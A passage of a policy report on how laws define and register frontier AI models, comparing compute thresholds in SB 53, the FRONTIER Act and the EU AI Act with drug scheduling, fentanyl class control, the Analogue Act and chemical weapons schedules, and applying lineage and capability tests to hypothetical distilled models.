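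Congress could grant a broader power, such as permission to set whatever "technical conditions" define a frontier model, but its use could be challenged under the major questions doctrine. This doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022 in *West Virginia v. EPA*, requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. For example, an agency with this power might use a compute threshold for ten years, until someone invents a kind of AI that needs very little compute. If the agency then added a capability test, a sceptical court could hold that Congress never clearly approved such a large extension of the law.

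A related doctrine forbids Congress to hand over its legislative power. The current test is easy to meet, and the Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Some justices want a stricter test.

Congress could reduce these risks by writing a statute that lets the agency choose among training compute, spending and tests of specified dangerous abilities, and that states the risks the definition is meant to cover. The agency would still have trouble adopting a metric nobody had thought of, but it could respond to the problems already visible in 2026.

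### The powers that exist now

The EU gives its regulator more discretion. *Article 51* lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a binding measure that the European Parliament or the member governments can block. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators as technology changes, and it can designate an individual model while a general change is pending.

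The Commission has been slow to use the power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and member governments had urged an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, so part of the pressure in Europe is to raise the threshold. Anthropic, by contrast, wants the American threshold lowered to 10^25.

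In California, only the legislature can change the definitions in SB 53, including that of a frontier model. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them. The first recommendation is due within weeks, so the process is untested. Even if legislators agreed at once, a new definition would probably not apply before 2028. At the threefold rate, the compute needed for a given ability would by then have fallen by about two-thirds.

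The department can recommend a new metric as well as a new number, and a definition passed by the legislature would avoid the disputes over agency power. A 2024 federal bill had a similar plan, with recommendations to Congress at least every two years (AGORA, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

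### A threshold that could only rise

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a federal registry of large frontier developers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September.

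The bill defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations. To count as large, a developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. The laboratory in the earlier example, which spends $600 million a year and earns $10 million, would meet the spending requirement but not the revenue requirement.

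A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review these thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusions. The Under Secretary could change them by regulation after notice and comment. A change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations.

But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, which fits badly with the bill's own criteria. Those call for thresholds that cover the models and developers posing catastrophic risk, exclude the rest, and take account of better algorithms. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If the Under Secretary found in 2028 that models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could help a novice make a biological weapon, only Congress could bring them under the law. The Under Secretary couldn't switch to a capability test either.

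The supercomputer limit only needed to rise, because the main worry was that it would catch ordinary products. AI thresholds may need to move in either direction. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) calls the rulemaking power "narrow", which would benefit small developers, who could be sure that no official would suddenly extend the law to them. But the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind, and the summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. If the federal threshold became too high, the states would have trouble filling the gap.

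The new office might also struggle to meet its deadlines. It would have 180 days to write several sets of rules, including one defining which changes to a model count as substantial. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the bill provides no funding or hiring authority for the office.

At the other extreme, another House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would direct a cabinet secretary to set "capability or other thresholds" and to designate the models and developers covered. The secretary could respond to almost any technical change, and the express grant of power would help the secretary in court. But developers would learn very little from the statute about whether it applied to them.

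### The case against easy updating

Developers plan large training runs months ahead. If Alder starts a run of 8 × 10^25 operations under a threshold of 10^26, and officials cut the threshold to 5 × 10^25 halfway through, Alder may need security measures that it should have had from the start. Frequent changes would remove much of the predictability that makes a compute threshold attractive. The FRONTIER Act's delay of 180 days is reasonable for routine changes, but it would be far too long if a model turned out to be dangerous. Emergency powers over that particular model would then work better than a new threshold for everyone.

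An agency that can easily move a threshold will hear constantly from companies that want it moved. In the supercomputer case, the committee advising the Commerce Department on the metric included representatives of companies whose products were subject to the controls. When the Bureau of Industry and Security raised several related limits in 2023, it said industry groups had recommended the new levels in consultation with it.

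The companies were often right, since a limit that covered desktop computers would have been absurd. But they also had a reason to stress the cost of the controls, and China bought only about 3 percent of American exports of computers and components in 2004. Officials found it easier to show that a faster computer was already on sale abroad than to work out what a foreign army could do with it. GAO complained mainly that they had not analyzed these military uses.

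AI regulators will depend on developers even more, because developers hold most of the evidence about training efficiency and dangerous abilities. A rule requiring that evidence to be published with each proposed change, along with a record of which companies asked for the change, would help outsiders judge whether it was justified. Congress required a justification for each increase in the supercomputer threshold, but the increases took effect even when GAO found the justification inadequate. A stronger rule would keep the old threshold in place until an independent reviewer confirmed that the agency had done the analysis.

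## What happens when dangerous substances are listed by name or by class?

Drug makers have spent decades altering their products to stay off official lists. Under the US Controlled Substances Act of 1970, officials mostly list drugs one at a time, by chemical name. Since 2018, US law has also covered a whole class of chemicals related to the painkiller fentanyl, including many that may never have been made. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lists chemicals, but its ban doesn't depend on whether a chemical is listed.

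### How a drug gets onto an American list

The Controlled Substances Act has five lists of drugs, called schedules, and placing a drug on one of them is called scheduling. Schedule I, which has the strictest controls, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safe use under medical supervision. Heroin and LSD are on it, and people may legally make or possess them only for approved research. Fentanyl is on Schedule II because doctors use it for severe pain, and cough medicines with a little codeine are on Schedule V.

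Companies, doctors and researchers who handle these drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), keep records and accept inspections. The Act therefore combines a list of substances with a register of those who handle them.

Congress can schedule a drug by passing a law. Otherwise the DEA needs a scientific evaluation from the Food and Drug Administration, which considers eight factors, as set out in GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021):

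- the drug's potential for abuse;
- the evidence on its effects in the body;
- the state of scientific knowledge about it;
- the history and current pattern of abuse;
- the scope, duration and significance of abuse;
- the risk to public health;
- how likely users are to become dependent on it;
- whether it is an immediate ingredient of a drug already on a schedule.

A senior health official then makes a recommendation, and the DEA can't schedule the drug if the official recommends against control. A U.S. Department of Justice brief explains that anyone harmed by a decision to schedule a drug can challenge it in a federal appeals court. So a law enforcement agency can't settle the scientific question alone. Executive Order 14409 puts no comparable check on the National Security Agency when it decides which AI models count as frontier models.

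This procedure was too slow for new drugs, so in October 1984 Congress added a temporary power. The DEA could put a drug on Schedule I for a year to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", according to the court in *U.S. v. Spain*. A temporary listing can now last two years, or three if permanent scheduling is under way. The DEA has to consider only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its scope and the risk to public health.

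Even this route can take years, because officials usually need evidence that people are already abusing the drug. In late 2008, for example, American customs officers found synthetic cannabinoids, manufactured drugs that act on the same receptors as cannabis, in herbal smoking mixtures. The DEA gave notice in November 2010 that it would list five of them, and did so in March 2011. The formal steps took a little over three months, but the listing came more than two years after the first find.

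### Why naming drugs one at a time fails

Once the DEA had listed five synthetic cannabinoids by name, makers had a reason to sell others. In July 2012 Congress listed more by name and added several chemical classes. By May 2013 the DEA was using its temporary power to list three more that fell outside those classes.

The maker of a new drug has most of the advantages here. A small change to a molecule can preserve its effect while making it legally a different substance, and the maker can read the schedules before deciding what to produce. Officials have to find the new drug, identify it and gather evidence of harm before they can act, and by then the maker may have switched to another one.

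New substances are still appearing. By 6 August 2026, 155 countries and territories had reported a total of 1,525 new psychoactive substances to the UN's drug office (UNODC, 2026). These are, roughly, recreational drugs that weren't covered by the UN's drug treaties when they first appeared. The total was 1,396 in October 2025, according to UNODC's *Record high of 688 individual NPS reported worldwide in 2024* (2025), so it grew by about three a week. Synthetic cannabinoids made up 24 percent of the 110 substances that countries reported for the first time in 2025/6, about 15 years after the DEA first listed any.

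International listing is much slower. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counts 755 new psychoactive substances on the market in 2024, including 118 that had never been seen before. UNODC's *World Health Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling* (2026) reports that the WHO recommended three for international control after a meeting in October 2025.

The comparison makes the backlog look worse than it is. A new drug stays on a national market for less than two years on average, so many disappear before they do much harm, and officials can reasonably concentrate on the ones that persist. But a two-year procedure will often end after the drug has gone. Some drugs also probably disappear because makers replace them once officials list them.

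### Listing everything related to fentanyl

Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. Its chemical relatives, or analogues, range from weaker than fentanyl to far stronger. Traffickers kept producing new analogues as the DEA listed existing ones. A federal researcher and a US attorney both compared this to whack-a-mole.

On 29 December 2017, the DEA gave notice that it would temporarily control a whole class of "fentanyl-related substances" (DEA, 2017). It issued the order 39 days later, on 6 February 2018. The class covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of chemical change, unless officials have listed it separately. A forensic chemist who has identified a seized powder can therefore tell whether the order covers it without knowing how it affects people.

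Congress extended the order several times, most recently to 30 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025). It then made control of the class permanent through the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (HALT Fentanyl Act), which became law on 16 July 2025.

The Act lets the attorney general publish a list of substances that fit the definition. But if a substance fits, its absence from the list "does not negate the control status". The list gives chemists and police a convenient reference, and a trafficker can't escape control by making a substance that officials haven't yet added.

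### What the class listing achieved

The 2018 order appeared to work well. GAO found that law enforcement reports of fentanyl analogues that the DEA had not listed by name fell by 89 percent, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019.

Much of this fall may come from how GAO counted. Shortly before the order, the DEA had listed 11 analogues by name, so GAO left them out of the later figure. Police reported those 11 analogues 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019, and adding these reports raises the later figure to 5,852. If the earlier figure included the same 11 analogues, as seems likely, the total fell by about 17 percent. The order may still have discouraged traffickers from inventing new analogues, which was its main purpose, but GAO did not try to establish what caused the decline.

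US attorneys had brought only eight cases that relied on the class by December 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* shows that federal courts sentenced two people for trafficking these substances in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020, compared with 895 and 1,023 for fentanyl itself. There may have been few cases because the order deterred traffickers, or because it had little left to cover once the DEA had named the most common analogues.

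The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank that opposed making the class permanent, argued that the order had reduced neither deaths nor trafficking. The wider problem did remain, with more than 50,000 Americans dying from overdoses involving synthetic opioids in the year to July 2020. But deaths involving fentanyl had risen in 2018 while those involving its analogues fell, which suggests that traffickers were going back to fentanyl itself. When every variant is as illegal as the original, traffickers have less reason to make one. The class listing could close the legal loophole for new variants without reducing demand for opioids.

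China's experience was similar. It began controlling fentanyl-related substances as a class on 1 May 2019. US border officials made 352 seizures of fentanyl and its analogues from China in fiscal year 2018, and 10 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669, as criminal groups there imported ingredients and made the drug themselves. Shipments from China had begun to fall before the Chinese law took effect, so GAO couldn't say how much of the shift the law had caused.

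### Opioids outside the class

Nitazenes are synthetic opioids with a different chemical structure from fentanyl, so the fentanyl class doesn't cover them, however dangerous they are, and officials have to list them separately. Nitazenes and another group, the orphines, now account for the largest share of newly reported drugs that have spread across several continents. Nine countries on five continents have reported the nitazene protodesnitazene.

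China put nitazenes under a class control in July 2025, and UNODC then recorded more detections of orphines. Ten countries have now reported cychlorphine, the most common orphine. Makers probably caused part of this increase by switching from nitazenes to orphines when the law changed, but cychlorphine had been spreading since 2024, particularly in North America, so China's new rule can't be the only cause.

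A legislature could define the class by effect instead. A 2019 bill, the Modernizing Drug Enforcement Act, would have put opioids that act on a particular receptor on Schedule I, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Makers would have found it much harder to avoid the law by changing the molecule. But morphine acts on the same receptor, so the law would have needed exceptions for medicines, and officials would have had to test an unfamiliar substance before they knew whether it was covered. Legislators face much the same choice when they decide whether to define the AI systems they cover by training compute or by capability.

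### Harmless and useful members of the class

The fentanyl class includes thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows what most of them do. Scientists found that two analogues they studied had no potential for abuse. Those two are outside the class, but the class may contain others like them, and some could be useful medicines, possibly including a treatment for overdoses.

The normal procedure couldn't deal with this uncertainty. The DEA asked health officials for an eight-factor evaluation of the whole class. Three years after the temporary order they had not finished, and they doubted that anyone could evaluate so many substances, including some that didn't yet exist. The DEA couldn't make the class permanent without their evaluation. Congress, which isn't bound by the eight factors, made it permanent without the scientific review that a single drug would receive.

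A mistake can have severe consequences for defendants. Before 2018, prosecutors could charge someone over an unlisted drug "substantially similar" to a listed one, but they had to prove the similarity in each case. Now that the class is listed, they only have to show that the substance fits the chemical definition. Defence lawyers and civil rights groups warned that people could go to prison over a harmless substance, and that mandatory minimum sentences could apply to trace amounts. *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (Human Rights Watch, 2021) also warned of more pretrial detention and wider racial disparities in prisons. Despite these warnings, the HALT Fentanyl Act applies the mandatory minimums to the class.

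Scheduling also makes it harder to discover which substances are harmless. To remove one from Schedule I, officials need evidence about it, and researchers need permission to gather that evidence. The DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the class between 2018 and early 2021, though that count excludes anyone who was discouraged from applying. The median federal review of a complete new application took about two months, but researchers also need approval from their state and university, and the whole process can take more than a year.

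Congress responded to these complaints with several changes, which apply to all research on Schedule I drugs:

- A scientist already registered to study Schedule I or II drugs can start work 30 days after notifying the DEA, if a federal health, defence or veterans' department runs or funds the research, or if the drug has an exemption for clinical investigation.
- For an unregistered scientist doing the same kinds of research, the DEA must grant registration or begin proceedings to refuse it within 45 days.
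- A scientist registered for Schedule I research who is already studying a substance when it joins the schedule can carry on, after applying within 90 days for permission to work on it.
- One registration can cover several sites in the same city or county if a single institution controls them.

These changes are sensible, but Congress left out a faster way to remove a substance that proves harmless. A group of federal agencies had recommended one in 2019, and the Biden administration included one in its proposal for a permanent class, according to the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing (2021). Researchers can now show more quickly that a substance has no potential for abuse, but it stays on Schedule I until officials complete the full procedure or Congress passes another law. Another bill in the same Congress, the SAFE Act, would have created a faster route and let courts reconsider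 the sentences of people convicted over a substance that officials later removed.

### The chemical weapons list and the ban behind it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 members, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It took effect in April 1997 with three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or ingredients for weapons, and it has the strictest limits and the strictest rules on declarations and inspections. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that also have peaceful uses, and those on Schedule 3 are widely used in industry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members comply.

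The schedules didn't change for 23 years (Kelle, 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*). They omitted the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had begun developing in the 1970s. Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), the governments kept quiet during the negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and avoid publicising a new kind of weapon. Officials have a similar reason for keeping the American tests of AI hacking ability classified.

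In March 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent living in England, and his daughter. Britain accused Russia, which denied it. A local woman died that summer after finding a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding Novichoks to Schedule 1 that October, and Russia made a rival proposal a month later. Russia formally objected to the first proposal in April 2019, then dropped the most disputed part of its own in September.

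Members adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. They didn't have to ratify the change, which bound all of them 180 days after formal notification (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019). It took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack on Skripal.

Most of the new entries cover whole families of chemicals, but one names a single compound. Costanzi and Koblentz urged members to replace it with the family it belongs to, so that a weapons maker couldn't avoid the schedule by altering the compound.

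Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal before 2020. Under the treaty's general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* confirms that the criterion applies whether or not a chemical is on a schedule.

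Chlorine is on none of the treaty's schedules, and industry makes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, too much for inspectors to track. It is still a chemical weapon when an army releases it to kill people, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains. The treaty's negotiators stated in OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They determine what members must declare and what inspectors can check.

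An out-of-date schedule therefore leaves a gap in inspections, though not in the ban itself. Until June 2020, the Schedule 1 rules didn't require members to declare facilities that made Novichoks. Even after that, members didn't have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the site where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks were developed. If Russia finished before June 2020, it never had to declare the site under the new rules.

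The general purpose criterion also requires governments to judge intent, and they may disagree. The Trench notes that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the criterion. Kelle recommended that members reaffirm and clarify the criterion at their 2023 review conference.

### From molecules to models

A registry that named AI models one at a time would have the same weakness as the early drug listings. If the law named Alder's hypothetical model, Heron, Alder could train it a little further and release it under another name. A definition that covered Heron and every model derived from it would prevent this, but it would not cover an equally capable model from another company, much as the fentanyl class does not cover nitazenes. It would also be harder to apply than a chemical definition. A chemist can identify a seized powder, but an official with a copy of a model may not be able to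 prove that its developer distilled it from Heron.

A general clause in the law would help with misuse. It could forbid anyone to use any AI model to help make a biological weapon, whether or not the model was on the registry. If a model were missing from the registry, officials would have less information, but the misuse would still be illegal.

The comparison with chemical weapons does not hold for developers, because the treaty depends on what the holder of a chemical intends to do with it. Alder intends to sell a useful product, and the danger comes from a customer, a thief or the model itself. A clause based on dangerous abilities would therefore help more than one based on purpose, which would help little in deciding whether Alder had to register. Someone would still have to test for those abilities.

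Listing something harmless by mistake would also do less damage in an AI registry. Someone caught with a harmless member of the fentanyl class can go to prison, while the developer of a harmless model would mostly have extra paperwork. An AI registry can therefore use a broader definition than drug law, as long as it offers the quick way off the list that Congress left out of the HALT Fentanyl Act.

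## Do "substantially similar" clauses close the gaps?

In 1986, three decades before the DEA listed fentanyl's relatives as a class, Congress addressed altered drugs more generally with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, or Analogue Act. It covers unlisted drugs that are "substantially similar" to listed ones, a type of rule called an analogue clause. Prosecutors have used the Act to convict people over drugs that weren't on any schedule, but chemists and juries have often disagreed about which drugs it covers.

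### Two tests and a missing word

The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Congressional findings and declarations*, has three parts:

- the drug's chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug on Schedule I or II;
- its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to such a drug's, or greater;
- a particular person claims or intends that it has such an effect.

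The first part is a structure test, and the other two are versions of an effect test. The U.S. Code's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues* requires courts to treat an analogue intended for human consumption as a Schedule I drug. Approved medicines are exempt.

Sellers responded by printing "not for human consumption" on their packets. One company, Zencense, sold synthetic cannabinoids as "potpourri" at about $7.50 a gram, more than 90 times the price of ordinary potpourri, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Galecki* (Collins, 2023). Since 2018 the Act has listed price and marketing among the factors a court may consider, and a label alone can't prove that a drug was not for consumption.

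The definition has an "or" before its last part and no conjunction after its first, so read literally, any one part is enough. In *United States v. Forbes*, a trial court ruling, Babcock (1992) explained why that reading can't be right. It would make caffeine and alcohol analogues because of their effects, and it would make powdered sugar an analogue if someone sold it as cocaine. An earlier House bill had an "and" after the structure test, but Congress removed the word without explanation. Most appeals courts now require similar structure plus either version of the effect test. The Supreme Court hasn't decided the question, and the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. McCray and Criminal Sentences for Fentanyl Analogue Offenses* still joins the two tests with "or".

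### The drug that divided the DEA's chemists

*Forbes* concerned AET, an antidepressant that the drug company Upjohn introduced in 1960 and withdrew several years later because of toxic side effects in some patients. Anyone could still buy it from chemical suppliers. Prosecutors called it an analogue of DMT and DET, two hallucinogens on Schedule I. One DEA chemist agreed because all three belong to the same chemical family, but another disagreed because a nitrogen-containing part of the molecule is different in AET. A federal prosecutor had already declined to charge Forbes over AET because of this disagreement, and Forbes had obtained the report that described it.

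A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. Babcock found both faults and dismissed the case, but the ruling covered only AET. Officials later put AET on Schedule I by name.

Other courts have upheld the Act. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit quoted a 2005 decision saying that every federal appeals court to consider the question had done so. Some of those cases were easy, such as one in the Eleventh Circuit involving GBL, a chemical that has no effect of its own but that the body quickly turns into GHB, a listed drug.

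### What the seller has to know

In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of a man who supplied "bath salts", drugs with effects like cocaine's, to a video shop in Virginia. The trial judge had told the jury to convict if McFadden knowingly distributed a drug with similar effects to a controlled one and meant people to consume it. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must also prove either that the seller knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know which substance it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act.

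The Court thought this requirement would reduce the problem of vagueness, and it does protect some people who acted in good faith. *United States v. Makkar* (Gorsuch, 2015), written before Gorsuch joined the Supreme Court, overturned the convictions of two Oklahoma shopkeepers who had offered to let state police test their incense and to stop selling it until the results came back. The trial judge had let the jury infer that the shopkeepers knew the incense's chemical structure because they knew its effect. Gorsuch pointed out that aspirin and Tylenol both relieve pain, although most scientists put them in different chemical groups.

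But it is odd to require people to know something about which experts have only opinions. Gorsuch called the meaning of "substantially similar" an open question. The Fourth Circuit has suggested that the Act's vagueness may deserve reconsideration in the right case.

### One compound, several verdicts

Zencense's owners, Galecki and Ritchie, sold a cannabinoid called XLR-11 before officials had listed it. Prosecutors said it was an analogue of JWH-018, which was on Schedule I. The two molecules have the same core, but XLR-11 has a different ring attached to that core and a fluorine atom on its tail.

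The government's chemist thought these changes made little difference to how the drug binds to receptors in the body. The defence's chemist called the new ring a significant change, and a former DEA chemist testified to having told the agency that the two structures were substantially different. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Felman, Yanes and Breslow, 2024), the defendants' request for a Supreme Court hearing, adds that the government's chemist accepted that reasonable chemists could disagree. It also describes a group of independent scientists that tried to agree on criteria for similarity and disbanded without agreeing on any. The petition is partisan, but the trial testimony supports its main point, that chemists can agree on the exact structure of two molecules and still disagree about which differences matter.

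The jury convicted both men, and each received a 20-year sentence. Collins upheld the drug convictions and wrote that one way to prove similar structure is to show that two drugs share a significant core and that the remaining differences don't materially change the drug's relevant characteristics. Felman and colleagues object that the core in this case, an indole, is common in medicines. If almost any drug with an indole passes the first half of the standard, the drug's effect decides the second half, and the structure test adds very little. Collins did say that the two tests remain distinct, but it's hard to see what the structure test added in this case.

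Other juries reached different results. A Texas jury acquitted a retailer that had sold the same Zencense products. Another jury convicted a seller named Way over the same compound under a different name (Ninth Circuit, 2020). Galecki and Ritchie's jury acquitted them over AM-2201, which differs from JWH-018 by one fluorine atom and so resembles it more closely than XLR-11 does. Jurors don't give reasons, and some of these acquittals may reflect doubts about what the sellers knew.

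Whether two drugs are substantially similar is a question of fact, which each jury decides on the evidence it hears, so one verdict doesn't settle the next case. According to Felman and colleagues, the government doesn't publish a list of the drugs it considers analogues. A seller who wants to obey the law can therefore misjudge whether a drug is an analogue, even after consulting a good chemist.

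### Can a formula measure similarity?

Drug researchers often measure similarity with the Tanimoto coefficient, which is the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If two molecules share 30 features out of 50, the coefficient is 0.6. But the coefficient depends on which features the software counts. With another list, the same pair might share 45 out of 60, for a coefficient of 0.75. If the law set the cut-off at 0.7, the pair would count as substantially similar under the second list but not the first.

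Chemists' judgements correlate with such scores to some extent, so the scores are useful for sorting new drugs. RAPS (2019), a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a Food and Drug Administration tool called PHASE that compares new substances with controlled ones and can warn police about them early. But a score can't replace the legal judgement. The software company Certara checked its algorithm by asking six medicinal chemists to judge 200 pairs of molecules, so expert opinion was still the standard.

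It would be better for officials to decide once, before anyone is charged. The U.S. House bill *Stop the Importation and Trafficking of Synthetic Analogues Act of 2017*, which never became law, would have created a new schedule for drugs with a similar structure and an actual or predicted effect. Brisson (2020), in a law review article, recommended banning whole classes of drugs.

The Analogue Act has been most useful against blatant sellers of close copies, but it didn't stop the copying. Zencense changed its ingredient each time officials listed the old one, and one employee testified that "we were just staying one step ahead of legality". The DEA still had to list XLR-11 by name in May 2013.

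### Britain's ban by effect

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 covers any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, whatever its chemical structure. Babcock had worried that an effect test alone would make caffeine and alcohol illegal. Parliament avoided this by exempting them, along with nicotine, medicines, food and already controlled drugs. Supplying any other substance for its psychoactive effect is punishable by up to seven years in prison, but simple possession is legal outside prisons.

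A shop selling XLR-11 could not have defended itself by arguing about rings and fluorine atoms. Disputes were about the exemptions instead. In 2017, prosecutions over nitrous oxide collapsed because the defence argued that the gas was a medicine, until the Court of Appeal ruled that canisters sold for recreation weren't exempt. The government's advisers had also concluded that poppers fell outside the Act because they affect the brain only indirectly, by widening blood vessels.

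A 2018 Home Office review found that the Act had largely ended open sales. More than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling these drugs, and use among adults had fallen. But street dealers had taken over some of the trade, and synthetic cannabinoids were still doing serious harm among homeless people and prisoners. Banning drugs by their effect closed the legal loophole more completely than the American law did.

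### New Zealand's burden on the seller

New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act 2013 went further by banning the sale of any new recreational drug until its seller had satisfied a regulator that it posed no more than a low risk of harm. While the regulator set up the full process, several dozen existing products stayed on sale under interim approvals. This was a form of grandfathering, which lets existing products stay lawful without meeting the test for new ones. The number of shops selling these drugs fell from several thousand to about 150.

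After public protests, Parliament cancelled the interim approvals in May 2014. It also barred applicants from using animal tests to show that a product was low-risk, which left them with no practical way to gather the evidence. When the Ministry of Health reviewed the Act about five years after it passed, no product had won full approval, so a law meant to create a small legal market had become a ban.

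Placing the burden on the seller, who knows most about the product, gives the seller a reason to test it. But this works only if there is a test that a safe product can pass. McKernon and colleagues left a safety standard out of their registry because they thought no such test existed for AI.

### What would make two AI models similar?

The equivalent of a drug's effect is what an AI model can do, as measured by test scores. A drug's structure has at least three possible equivalents.

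The first way to test for similarity is to compare the models' weights. This would catch a copy of Heron that someone had fine-tuned and renamed, because most of the weights would be nearly the same. It would miss distillation, since a distilled model usually has fewer weights in a different arrangement and they can't be matched to the original's.

Architecture would be far too broad a test of similarity. Nearly all large language models use variations on one design, the transformer, so a model that writes recipes would count as "similar" to one that breaks into networks. The transformer would have the same role as the indole in *Galecki*.

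The most promising test of whether a model is "substantially similar" to a registered one is lineage, meaning whether the developer trained it on the registered model's outputs. Developers can do this unintentionally because the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text, so a law would have to specify deliberate use or a minimum amount.

New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, covered a model distilled from a larger one only if the two had similar capabilities, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*. The Act therefore combined lineage with capability, much as most courts combine structure with effect for drugs.

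The clause also had two gaps. First, its $5 million floor exempted models trained with up to about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, at the price used earlier for SB 1047 ($139 million for 10^26 operations). Second, it covered only models distilled from a frontier model that met the main compute and cost test. A developer could have distilled a model below the floor and used it to train a more expensive one, which the clause would not have covered because the first model did not meet the main test.

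New York's amended Act drops the clause, which was the only part of the definition aimed at copies. The Act now defines a frontier model by training compute alone, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains, so a distilled model counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations.

### Deciding one case

Suppose Alder has registered Heron, and Birch, a small firm, has distilled it into a copy called Finch. Finch took 10^24 operations to train, which is below both New York's threshold and the EU's. On a test of 200 hacking tasks, Heron completes 170 (85 percent) and Finch completes 162 (81 percent).

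Finch is similar to Heron under a structure test based on lineage, but not under one based on weights. It also counts as similar under an effect test, because chance alone would typically move the gap between two such scores by nearly four points, so testers couldn't be confident that Heron was better. A clause requiring similarity in both lineage and effect would therefore cover Finch. New York's original clause would not have covered it, because training Finch cost only about $1.4 million.

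Two other invented models show where the tests diverge:

| Model | Lineage test | Effect test | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finch, distilled from Heron, scores 81 percent | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Recipe assistant distilled from Heron, scores 6 percent | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Rival's model, trained independently, scores 84 percent | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

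Requiring both tests makes sense in drug law, where a mistake can send someone to prison. For AI, it would leave out the rival's model, which is as dangerous as Finch. An effect test alone would cover both models, but it amounts to a capability threshold set at Heron's score and, like SB 1047's performance clause, would eventually cover models that had become ordinary.

Birch could have predicted the result of the lineage test before training Finch, but not the result of the effect test or the combined one. It already knew that it would use Heron's outputs. It could check whether Heron was registered if the registry listed models, as the EU's is meant to, but New York's list would show only Alder's name. Birch couldn't know Finch's score until it had trained the model. Even then, it couldn't tell whether 81 was "substantially similar" to 85 unless the law gave a margin, and it couldn't run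 the test at all if officials kept it classified.

A law could partly fix this by covering any model that scores within, say, ten points of a registered model on a published test. Birch could then find out before release whether its model Finch is covered. But it could also train Finch to score just outside that range, as drug makers alter molecules to fall just outside a legal definition.

Lineage would work better as a reason to test a model than as a reason to register it. Birch would have to tell the registry that it had distilled a registered model and submit Finch for testing before release. Officials would then decide whether Finch belonged on the list and publish their decision. If they listed it, the full duties would apply from that date. The recipe assistant would go through the same process but have no further duties afterwards. The published decision would settle Finch's status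 for everyone, including hospitals and other businesses considering using it, whereas no jury verdict on XLR-11 could settle that drug's status for everyone. A dishonest developer could still hide where its training data came from, so officials would need the power to inspect training records. They would also still need a capability threshold for the rival's model.

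## How much can a model's capability change after registration?

If officials tested Finch and published a decision, it would describe what Finch could do that week, with the tools the testers had. Capability drift is a change in what a registered system can do, or is known to be able to do, after registration. It can happen in four ways:

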